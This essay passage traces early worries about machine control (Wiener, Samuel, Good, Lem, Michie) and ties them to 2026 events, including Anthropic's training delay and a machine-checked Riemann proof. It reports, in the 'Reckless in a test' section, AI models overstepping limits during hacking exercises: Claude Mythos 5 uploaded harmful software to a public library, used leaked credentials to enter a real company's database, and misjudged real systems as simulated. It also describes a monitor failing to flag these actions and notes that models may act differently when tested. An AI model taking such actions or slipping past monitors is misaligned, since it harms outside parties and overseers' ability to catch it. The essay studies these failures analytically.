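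Vinge admitted he had not found a clearly safe route. He thought amplifying individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite", because millions of years of evolution have made people treat competition as deadly. A mind built from scratch might turn out kinder. Even the best outcome troubled him, because he thought a person who lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing or become like a repeating tape, and a mind that grew enough might feel little kinship with the person it had once been.

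### A delay of six weeks

Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible. Even if every government were terrified of it, he wrote, each advance in automation would bring such an economic or military advantage that banning the advance would only ensure that someone else made it first.

Anthropic has since provided a small test. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused general release of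 new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

So a company in a fierce race did slow down without waiting for its rivals, but it gave up only part of its lead. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and about 15 per cent of a nine-month lead.

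The delay probably sets AI as a whole back by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic postponed only one stage of its work and its competitors could carry on.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay hurt Anthropic much. Nobody outside the company can check the original date, and Anthropic had already disclosed in its October share prospectus a delay of more than a month. It had also released new models three weeks before the announcement. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day, though index funds also had to buy them.

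The test has another weakness. Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he might have refused to stop even without rivals. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell how much of his reluctance comes from competition.

Vinge may also have exaggerated how easily others would take the lead. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from the American laboratories. If the leaders slow down, the followers have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. This argument is weaker for competition between American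 companies, which are only a few months apart.

His claim about frightened governments is too strong as well. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a mathematical model of a race in which, under some conditions, both sides would rather pause but each fears that the other will not. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a country and losing costs it 10. Suppose also that any race, even by one country alone, carries a 20 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would cost each country 100, so the expected cost is 20. If both race, each is equally likely to win. One country's expected results are then:

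| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 0 | −30 |
| Country races | −10 | −20 |

A country does best to match its rival, whether the rival pauses or races. Fear can therefore hold both back, contrary to what Vinge wrote, but only if each is confident that the other has stopped. The 1963 test-ban treaty covered only nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance, and left out underground ones. A pause in AI training would be hard to verify from a distance, because a data centre training a more powerful AI looks, from outside, just like one answering users' questions.

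## Losing control through speed and badly stated purposes

Norbert Wiener thought that people could lose control of machines even without superhuman intelligence or a race between countries. He made the case in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May. He was attacking the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, which people took to mean that they could always step in and change its course. His article does not separate two dangers. A machine may act too fast for people to correct it, or it may carry out an instruction that differs from what they wanted. Either can happen without the other, and they need different remedies.

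### Criticism that comes too late

Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build, sooner or later. He worried that it would be later. If a machine finishes a job in an hour and its owners need a month to work out what it did, their understanding cannot prevent any damage. As a rough formula,

harm before correction = harm per hour × hours until someone stops the machine

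The delay includes the time people take to notice that something is wrong, understand it and act. Making the machine ten times as fast without shortening the delay multiplies the harm by ten.

A good off switch shortens only the last part of the delay. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with healthy muscles falls over because he can't feel the position of his limbs. People with a working switch may likewise not know when to use it. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener added that the boy might have drowned if he had needed to search his master's library for the spell to stop the broom.

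People can often stop a machine without understanding it. A fuse cuts off a dangerous current faster than any electrician could. Such devices work well where engineers know in advance what the danger looks like. But somebody has to decide what the fuse should react to, and one that reacts to the wrong thing gives no protection. Using a second machine to stop the first solves the problem of speed only if people have stated the second machine's purpose correctly.

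Wiener saw the same difficulty wherever two controllers work on very different time scales, even when people are the faster ones. His example was science, in which fifty years are like a day in a person's life. A scientist sees only a small part of this process and can hardly tell whether it is heading where she hoped. He concluded that rushing to use every new power is not always for the best. Machines that speed up research would let a scientist see more results in her lifetime but leave her less time to think about each one.

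### Getting what was asked for

A machine with the wrong purpose can do harm even if it is slow. Wiener illustrated this with "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a father receives a talisman that grants three wishes. He wishes for £200. An official from his son's factory then tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The father wishes for his son to come back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses his last wish to send it away. When he wished for the money, he had not thought to add that he wanted his son alive.

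Wiener also cited the genie in the *Arabian Nights*, but it is a less fitting example because the genie has sworn to kill the fisherman who frees him. The father's talisman bears him no ill will, and neither would a machine. Wiener had been using such fables for years. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an essay he wrote for The New York Times in 1949, which the editor rejected. In it he predicted that machines would do what people asked, even when people should have asked for something else.

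Wiener found a more practical example in the learning machines that played checkers. They could improve their own strategy, but the rules of the game fixed what counted as winning. That is harmless in checkers because people only want the machine to win. Wiener expected people to also use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such machines could not learn from experience, because enough nuclear wars to teach them would probably wipe out humanity. They would have to learn from war games with scoring rules that somebody had written. If the rules gave points for destroying enemy missiles but took none away for losing cities, a machine could get a winning score even if its own country was destroyed.

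In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener warned people to make sure that their criterion for winning was what they wanted and not "a formalization of what you want". He preferred machines that would work out what might happen if someone pushed the button and tell people when not to push it.

### Too many bottles

In Wiener's plainest example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, unsaleable bottles have bankrupted him.

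Suppose each bottle costs 6 cents to make and sells for 10 cents, and customers buy up to 100,000 a month. The owner wants profit, but he tells the machine to make as many bottles as possible, because bottles are easy to count.

| Bottles made per month | Bottles sold | Cost | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
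| 150,000 | 100,000 | $9,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 200,000 | 100,000 | $12,000 | $10,000 | −$2,000 |

Each extra bottle adds 4 cents of profit up to 100,000 bottles a month, so an owner who tried the machine at low output would have good reason to trust the bottle count as a measure of profit. After that, each extra bottle loses 6 cents. Under the same instruction, a machine that could make only 100,000 bottles a month would earn him the highest possible profit, while one that could make 200,000 would lose him money.

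Whether he recovers depends on how quickly he finds out. If he has $10,000 in the bank, his money lasts five months. If he checks the accounts every month, he can stop the machine with $8,000 left and sell the 100,000 surplus bottles the following month. If he checks them every six months, he will be bankrupt before he sees them. A machine that made two million bottles a month would use up his money in under three days, so even monthly accounts would come too late.

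A better instruction could also go wrong. A machine that maximises the number of bottles sold might give them away, and one that maximises this month's profit might skip repairs. He doesn't need a perfect instruction as long as he can see the results and revise it in time, which is how people manage most businesses. Speed and a badly stated purpose are therefore most dangerous together, because he may not be able to correct the instruction in time. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

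### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher whose checkers program made learning machines famous, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. In the passages quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. To believe otherwise, he wrote, is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

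Samuel was in a good position to judge, because his program regularly beat him and he knew how it worked. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports his explanation that it won through memory, accuracy and speed, without using any information or technique that a person couldn't know. Samuel expected programs to one day change their own rules, program other machines and design more powerful ones. But he insisted that people would first have to show them how, and that teaching a machine to imitate intelligent behavior takes more understanding than the behavior itself. In his view, people could therefore build cleverer machines only by learning more about thinking, and their control would grow with their understanding.

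Samuel's argument is much stronger than a denial that machines have feelings. Wiener had argued that human understanding must keep pace with what machines can do, and Samuel gave a reason to expect that it would. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) therefore called the field no threat to man. His argument works well for programs that people write one instruction at a time.

He also exposed the weakest part of Wiener's article, the comparison of machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. Wiener concluded that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. But a slave has wishes of his own that conflict with his master's, while a checkers program has no wishes and doesn't acquire any by getting better at checkers.

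### What a machine without a will can do

Samuel's reply does not rule out either of Wiener's dangers. The bottle machine has no will, yet it ruins its owner by following the instruction he gave it.

Wiener had already conceded that machines have no will. In a 1952 paper quoted in Samuel's *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he wrote that the danger lay not in "an independent will" but in "our own stupidities and shortcomings". In another draft of the same comments, Samuel agreed with this and complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Both men blamed people for the harm, but only Wiener treated this as a reason to worry about machines. Wiener had the better argument, because deciding who is at fault does not prevent harm. Engineers fit seat belts, for example, even though careless drivers cause crashes.

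Samuel's claim that a program outputs only what people put into it could mean that the output follows from what they put in, or that they knew the output in advance. All the theorems of Euclidean geometry follow from Euclid's axioms, but mathematicians needed centuries to find them. Similarly, Samuel gave his program the rules of checkers and a method of learning, but he did not foresee the moves that beat him. By his account, the program did in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. That speed explains its success without magic, but it also means that nobody could check the analysis before the program moved, which is the problem Wiener described.

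His "subsidiary intentions" make the other danger possible. A programmer who specifies a goal and rules for finding steps towards it has authorised steps he never considered. These might even include preventing people from switching the machine off.

Samuel allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently. He thought people were about as likely to build a reasonable copy of the brain as all Americans were to have heart attacks on the same night. Today's language models are not copies of the brain, but developers train them instead of writing instructions for each step. Developers can therefore build a capable machine without understanding how it works, which Samuel's argument ruled out for ordinary programs.

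Some of Samuel's contemporaries thought machines were dangerous because they were unlike people. According to Burck, the psychologist Ulric Neisser pointed out that a computer works only on its assigned problem, whereas people act on many motives at once. People are also expected to do the right thing when something unexpected happens. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler worried that a computer might plan a highway from physical measurements alone and make a place uglier. They also feared that military computers would react before the officers nominally in charge had time to decide.

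Burck found such warnings one-sided. He argued that a company that left its judgement to a machine would be vulnerable to smarter competitors. This is a good answer for the bottle factory, whose owner bears the loss himself, but competition doesn't protect people who live beside the highway. It can also reward a company that saves time by checking less.

### Good's two remarks on control

In the lecture that IBM printed in 1959, Good advised giving machines the aim of serving human beings. Earlier in the lecture, he had defined learning: an organisation with an aim learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for achieving that aim. Learning in this sense does not change the aim, so a machine that starts with a slightly wrong idea of service will get better at providing the wrong thing.

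"Serving human beings" is also too vague to be an instruction. Somebody has to decide which people the machine should serve, what it should do when their wishes conflict with their interests, and how to measure its success. If the measure is the number of complaints, the machine could score well by making it hard to complain. Good's aim was sensible, but he did not explain how to turn it into instructions a machine could follow.

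By 1965 he had attached a condition to his claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. The machine had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat notes that people who quote the claim often leave this condition out. He takes it to mean that Good did not expect people to know how to control the machine, so it would have to tell them. Read as a plan, this is circular:

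1. People do not know how to control the machine, so they ask it.
2. They can safely rely on its advice only if the machine is honestly trying to help them control it.
3. A machine that is honestly trying to do this is already docile.
4. People therefore have to know that the machine is docile before they can rely on its advice for keeping it so.

Statistics, Good's own field, shows how hard it is to get out of this circle. Suppose people think there is a 50 per cent chance that the machine is docile, and a 90 per cent chance that a docile machine would produce a convincing plan for its own control. If a machine that isn't docile is just as likely to produce one, a convincing plan is no evidence of docility, and the probability that the machine is docile stays at 50 per cent.

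Suppose instead that people can test the plan themselves, and their tests catch four out of five bad plans and reject no good ones. A machine that isn't docile then has an 18 per cent chance of getting its plan accepted. An accepted plan is five times as likely to come from a docile machine, so the probability that the machine is docile rises to about 83 per cent.

The advice is therefore useful only as far as people can check it without trusting the machine. They sometimes can, because recognising a good answer can be much easier than finding one, as Ashby assumed in proposing his amplifier. But an ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, also be better than anyone at devising bad plans that pass people's checks.

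A more promising approach is to start with a weaker machine whose advice people can check thoroughly, use it to help control a slightly stronger one, and so on. People would have to decide whether to trust the first machine without another machine's help, and mistakes could accumulate over later steps. If each step has an independent 99 per cent chance of preserving docility, the chance that it lasts through fifty steps is about 60 per cent.

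Good wrote only a few words about docility, which he presented as a condition. The condition is reasonable, but people still have to find a way to make the machine docile.

### Reckless in a test

During recent tests by Anthropic, its Claude models harmed outsiders while pursuing an assigned task. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents from hacking exercises in which each model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional target's computer. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet.

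The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded harmful software to a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that examine new software. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to get into a real company's database. The model had earlier looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. Nobody had shown it how to do this, although Samuel thought someone would have to. But every step served the assigned task, so the model's intentions at each step were subsidiary in Samuel's sense. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks or tried to hide what they did.

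Some of this fits Wiener's account well. Finding the text was a stand-in for the exercise's real purpose, measuring the models' abilities safely, and the instructions did not specify which computers were off limits. Unlike Wiener's bottle machine, which had no information about its owner's finances, Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was attacking real systems. At one point, it wrote in its reasoning that uploading the software to the real library would be an attack and not acceptable, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

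Anthropic later showed the evidence, one piece at a time, to other copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the exercise, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its steps. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and describes the models' willingness to risk harm for the sake of a task as "recklessness", both of which differ from taking instructions too literally.

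Clearer instructions helped, but not reliably. Researchers replayed parts of the incident with a reminder to stay within the limits of the task. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 per cent of the replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier. Another model had broken into outsiders' systems after its own target shut down. When researchers replayed that incident and gave the model permission to abandon an impossible task, it always gave up within four steps of losing its target. The pressure to finish seems to have been a large part of the problem, and permission to give up is easy to add.

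The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a person who was watching could have stepped in. But one incident took place in January and Anthropic found it only in August. The company then searched about 481 million records for similar cases. Its criticism came too late, as Wiener had feared, but mainly because the models were doing far more than anyone could watch, rather than because they acted too quickly.

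Anthropic was assessing its own products, though it has also given the evaluator METR wide access for an independent investigation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it later corrected this, admitting that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. The faulty connection is not the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

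In a simulated version of the worst incident, newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. A rate of 30 per cent is still far too high, and the rate in real use may differ.

Anthropic also checked whether a monitoring system based on another Claude model would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated, and about 50 per cent when researchers removed the reasoning. This is a bad sign for Good's hope that a machine could tell people how to control it, since the monitor did much better without the machine's own account of its actions.

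## Losing control because nobody understands the machine

Lem expected people to deliberately build machines that nobody understood. In earlier times, he wrote in *Summa Technologiae*, people who used a hammer or a bow knew both what it did and how it was made. No living person understands every device in a modern society, but somebody understands each one, so society as a whole understands them all. Lem thought cybernetics could end this collective understanding. Engineers might build a black box, and nobody would find out how it worked because nobody would need to.

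Lem pointed out that people already rely on systems they don't understand. Someone can jump over a ditch without being able to write down the mathematics of the jump. He also mentioned an experiment in which researchers fed powdered iron to a colony of single-celled animals and influenced their movements with a magnet, without knowing how each animal worked.

He also described how a black box could do harm while people were watching it. Suppose a black box regulates a country's economy and has to keep living standards high. It must announce every change it plans, and a board of human advisers can veto any of them. It calculates that population growth threatens living standards, and proposes adding a chemical that reduces fertility to the drinking water. The advisers refuse. Later it finds that the population grows more slowly where people take a certain medicine against tooth decay, so it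 proposes promoting the medicine. The advisers test the medicine on animals, see no effect on fertility and agree. But the medicine causes a mutation that lowers fertility when combined with a second mutation, which comes from a popular remedy for baldness. The tests missed this because the animals hadn't taken the remedy.

The machine reported everything it had detected, which was only the correlation. The advisers did their job honestly, but they did not know why the medicine slowed population growth, so they could not tell which other medicines to test it with. If people use 1,000 medicines, there are 499,500 pairs to test. Lem admitted that the example was crude, but he thought thalidomide, a sedative that had recently caused severe birth defects, made it believable. He concluded that scientists should use black boxes to study social problems, but that people should keep making the decisions.

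### Judgements and patches

In a 1959 paper, Good suggested that people would tend to say a machine had made a "judgement" when its designers and programmers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. He repeated this in a note to his 1962 essay and added that such judgements were likely in machines that learn by reinforcement, which strengthens whatever has worked.

On this definition, a decision stops being a judgement once an engineer works out its logic, even though the machine has not changed. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) make fun of a similar habit. Their imaginary critic agrees that a program able to summarise a newspaper would be intelligent, but takes this back after learning how one works.

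The word "judgement" also suggests that the decision deserves some trust. Patients trust an experienced doctor even when she can't fully explain a diagnosis, partly because of her track record and partly because other doctors think in much the same way and can usually tell when she is wrong. A machine can build a track record too, but it may make mistakes that no doctor would think to look for.

Lem and Good had unusual machines in mind, but Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that ordinary programs had already become incomprehensible. In a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) called "Incomprehensible Programs", he argued that large programs grow over many years as one programmer after another patches them, until nobody can state the rules by which they produce decisions. Nobody dares to change them much either, because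 altering a part that no one understands may wreck the whole system. He made an exception for programs built on a firm theory, such as DENDRAL, which is based on chemistry.

Paying programmers can partly fix the problem Weizenbaum described. Someone had a reason for writing each line of an old payroll program, so a patient programmer can usually work out the reason or replace the line. This doesn't work for a language model, because nobody chose the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

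### The human window

Michie feared that even well-maintained programs would become too hard to follow, because the most efficient way for a machine to solve a problem is rarely the way a person would solve it. He and Johnston arranged the possible methods on a scale. At one end, a machine looks up every answer in an enormous table and calculates almost nothing. The only explanation it can give for an answer is that the answer is in the table. At the other end, a machine stores little and searches through millions of possibilities. It can print out the entire search, but nobody could take it all in.

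The human window is the narrow band between these extremes, in which a machine uses about as much memory and calculation as a person does. Michie and Johnston estimate that a person doing mental work makes about 18 simple discriminations a second and can keep about seven items in mind. A person who needed only one discrimination per possibility would take 64 days without sleep to check a search of a hundred million possibilities.

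They thought a machine had to store its knowledge as concepts that people already use. Otherwise, even a friendlier screen would have nothing intelligible to show. Displaying more information can make things worse. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, operators made more mistakes because alarms, meter readings and print-outs overwhelmed them.

Michie and Johnston wanted a machine's decisions to be "not only scrutable but refutable", so that a person could follow the reasoning and show when it was wrong. Within eight months in 1979 and 1980, the American air defence centre sent out three false alerts of a Soviet missile attack. The first came from a training tape that an operator had loaded by mistake, the second from the failure of a single chip, and the third apparently from a deliberate attempt to reproduce the second. People cancelled each alert within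 minutes. Officers who can trace a warning to its source may discover a mistake like the training tape, but if they see only the warning, they have to believe it or ignore it.

Michie and Johnston wanted machines to stay inside the window only when lives or the economy were at stake, or when a problem was so hard that people and machines had to solve it together. If a program schedules jobs better than a manager can, the manager has little reason to care how. Doctors seem to have wanted explanations too. They were reluctant to use one program for diagnosing abdominal pain because it could not explain itself, and used it only under pressure from above, even though it might have saved lives. MYCIN, by contrast, could list the rules behind its advice. The book suggests that society might one day refuse to certify important systems whose strategies nobody can understand, much as it refuses to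 certify unsafe cars.

Michie and Johnston also disagreed with Good about which machine to fear first. Well before anyone built an ultraintelligent machine, they expected trouble from an "ultra-clever" one, which economic pressure had made efficient and impossible to understand. They would have given up some performance to avoid this, and thought the loss acceptable because computers, unlike people, keep getting cheaper.

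That trade-off is sensible for a hospital or an air force, but it may lose a company customers. Belle, a chess program by Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories, contained little knowledge of chess but examined several million positions before each move. Michie and Johnston report that it could beat 499 out of every 500 players. A company that insisted on a program that reasoned like a person would have sold a weaker one.

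In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino analyse how chess programs trade memory against time. They suggest that the human window gives some indication of what a machine's representations would have to be like to count as equivalent to human thinking. Michie did not need that equivalence, since a machine could explain itself in human terms without having a mind.

### Perfect play without reasons

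Thompson also supplied Michie's favourite example, a program that played certain chess endings perfectly because it had worked them out backwards. A simpler game shows the method. Two players take turns to remove one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces an empty pile has just lost. A player who faces one or two counters takes them all and wins. With three counters, either move leaves the opponent with a winning pile, so the player to move loses. The same reasoning fills in the rest:

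| Counters left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | loses | wins | wins | loses | wins | wins | loses |

Anyone who studies the table soon notices that a player facing a multiple of three loses. This rule replaces the table and covers piles of any size. It works because the opponent can always bring the total removed in each pair of turns to three.

A computer treats a chess ending in the same way:

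1. It lists every arrangement of the pieces, once with each side to move.
2. It marks the positions in which the defender is in checkmate.
3. It marks every position from which the attacker can reach one of these in a single move.
4. It marks every position in which all the defender's moves lead to positions already marked as won for the attacker.
5. It repeats the last two steps until it finds no new positions. The attacker cannot force a win from any position that remains unmarked.

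The resulting database gives the best move in every position but doesn't explain why it is best. In 1977 Thompson brought one to a conference in Toronto. It covered king and queen against king and rook, an ending with about four million positions. The side with the queen can nearly always force a win, and chess masters assumed that they knew how. Thompson invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to play the queen's side against his program. They repeatedly failed to win, although every position they faced was winnable. Players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending, but the program kept separating them. When the two men asked what its strategy was, Thompson could only tell them that it was in the table.

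In 1983 Thompson completed a database for two bishops against a knight. Chess theory had long held that a careful defender could draw this ending, but the database showed that the bishops generally win. In some positions the win takes 66 moves of perfect play. Under the rules at the time, a game was drawn after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. According to The Spectator's *Brace of bishops*, the international chess federation later allowed 75 moves for this ending.

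The Spectator's writer had won the ending in 1975, when it was still considered a theoretical draw. He didn't know the correct strategy, so he tried to crowd the enemy king and knight into a corner, and captured the knight after 25 moves. People, too, can evidently get the right result without understanding it, at least against an opponent who also lacks the database.

Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report that A. J. Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, only partly mastered the ending after studying it with the new database. They then turned to two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases. Three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to use their comments publicly. Michie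 and Hayes-Michie thought the problem's complexity had awed the other ten, though those grandmasters may also have been busy with other work.

A player can still benefit from a database without mastering the whole ending. In 1992 the grandmasters Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game that could lead to an ending with two bishops against a knight. *A Database as a Second* recounts that Timman studied published computer analysis before play resumed, and won. He had to understand only the positions he was likely to meet. The article says databases had otherwise had little effect on grandmaster play.

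Michie's remedy was to have machines turn their knowledge into rules that people could read. *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982) added intelligibility to the usual aims of machine learning, which were to make information more accurate, more plentiful or cheaper. Programs could already derive rules from examples, but the rules were often unreadable. In a thesis on "structured induction", Alen Shapiro used examples supplied by an expert to produce rules that classified chess endings correctly and that people could understand.

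This approach relies on people to supply concepts, so it becomes harder where people have none. Fifteen years after the two-bishops database, *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks* (Haworth and Velliste, 1998) still described getting knowledge out of such databases as a challenge. The counter game has a short rule because its table repeats every three columns, but a chess ending may not have one. It may need thousands of exceptions, too many for anyone to remember even with a better teacher.

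### A proof that only a computer had read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude in about six weeks. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. This limits how far the number of primes can differ from mathematicians' estimates. Alpöge's proof had about 17 million lines of Lean in more than 175,000 files. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the files contained any comments.

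The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), they checked the steps and confirmed that the formal statement matched Riemann's hypothesis and rested on no unproven assumptions. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that someone rebuilt the whole project on an isolated computer and obtained an identical file of more than 61 billion bytes.

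Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives two reasons why it isn't circular for one computer to check another's work. A small part of Lean, the kernel, does all the checking, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others. Lean also works quite differently from Claude, because the kernel rejects any step that does not follow from the rules, whereas a language model produces what is statistically plausible.

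So mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true but not why. ENTER.CO quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who thought the proof was extremely likely to be correct but that no human yet understood it. Alpöge admitted that he did not understand all of its arguments either.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* mentions a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. He had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it. Masullo presumably understands his argument, but nobody can yet be sure that it is right.

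Mathematicians care about the difference because a proof of a famous problem is valuable mainly for its ideas, which a certificate from Lean doesn't reveal. Terence Tao, quoted by Understanding AI, said in March that people prize problems like this one partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

Volunteers immediately tried to shrink the proof. They found that the final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of it. The rest was necessary groundwork, much of it established mathematics missing from Lean's library. Their automatic tools could remove only about 8 per cent of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a complete rewrite that was 76,000 lines long and a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. A mathematician who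 checked one line a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 145 years for the original and less than eight months for the shorter rewrite.

Claude could rewrite the proof this drastically without anyone worrying about new mistakes, because Lean could check the result. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran several checking programs on the compact version and found no errors, but warns that the shorter code is still very different from an argument written for people.

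Human explanations also appeared quickly. Rubinstein's first account ran to 265 pages and left several intermediate results without a readable proof. By the beginning of December he had explained the central argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The argument connects prime numbers with elliptic curves and theta functions, and constructs objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. The conflict between these requirements gives the bound needed to prove the hypothesis. Two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, follow the proof in ordinary mathematical language, but AI wrote much of them and no person had fully reviewed them.

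Wiener feared that people would understand a machine's work too late. In this case the delay did no harm, because a proof does nothing while it goes unread. Formal checking can even help people understand a proof. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, asked the Lean community to check one of his own proofs. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* says that no one else knew the area well enough to vouch for it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) notes that he wanted the community to clarify the argument as well as validate it.

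A person can direct the machine without understanding the argument it produces. Alpöge successfully steered Claude towards the approaches he thought promising, even though near the end it went further than he could follow. A mathematician who eventually understands every step of the proof will not know from this how Claude found it or what Claude would do with another assignment. Lean's certificate covers only the proof file, not the system that wrote it, so a proof checker could not have predicted the break-in by Mythos 5, another Claude model.

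### Reading the network

To learn about the machine itself, researchers look inside the neural network. Each artificial neuron adds up numbers it receives from other neurons, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. Most researchers have believed that finding out what makes each neuron active would reveal very little about the network because, on the standard view, a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, like a hole in Good's card index.

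Researchers have therefore used additional programs to separate the mixed activity into patterns that each stand for one thing. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern in one of its Claude models that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened the pattern, the model mentioned the bridge in its answers to unrelated questions and described itself as the bridge. Understanding one small part of the model let them change its behaviour, though not in a useful way.

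Recent work suggests that a neural network's neurons may be easier to understand than most people thought. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that individual neurons are mostly understandable. He estimated that, when positive and negative activity are counted separately, about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

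If these results hold for other models, researchers can start from the network's own parts instead of constructing new ones. But 90 per cent is an estimate for a single model, and a neuron may do one job when its activity is positive and another when it is negative. At that rate, 100,000 neurons in a network of a million would have no single main job, and the model could use them for something important.

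Researchers would also have most of their work left after learning what every neuron does. Berliner and Day had known for decades how each chess piece moves, but they could not see why Thompson's program separated its king and rook. A model's decision depends on many neurons acting together, and a complete account of it could fall outside the human window even if each neuron had a clear label. Just reading a million labels at ten seconds each would take nearly a year and a half of ordinary working days, without considering how the neurons combine.

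### Do people need to understand what they control?

Michie could rely on MYCIN's explanations because the rules it displayed were the same ones that produced its advice. He and Johnston also proposed that factory robots should talk to each other aloud so that human supervisors could listen in. Language models can likewise write out their reasoning in English, but this text is itself part of the model's output and may leave out some of what led to its decision. It can also be mistaken without being deceptive, like the reasoning that misled Anthropic's monitor about Mythos 5's break-in. An explanation helps people control a machine only if they can check it against something else.

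People also control many things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, because they could see what it did to patients. Good checks can replace an explanation of how a machine works, and they replace it completely when the machine's output is a proof. But unlike aspirin, a capable AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

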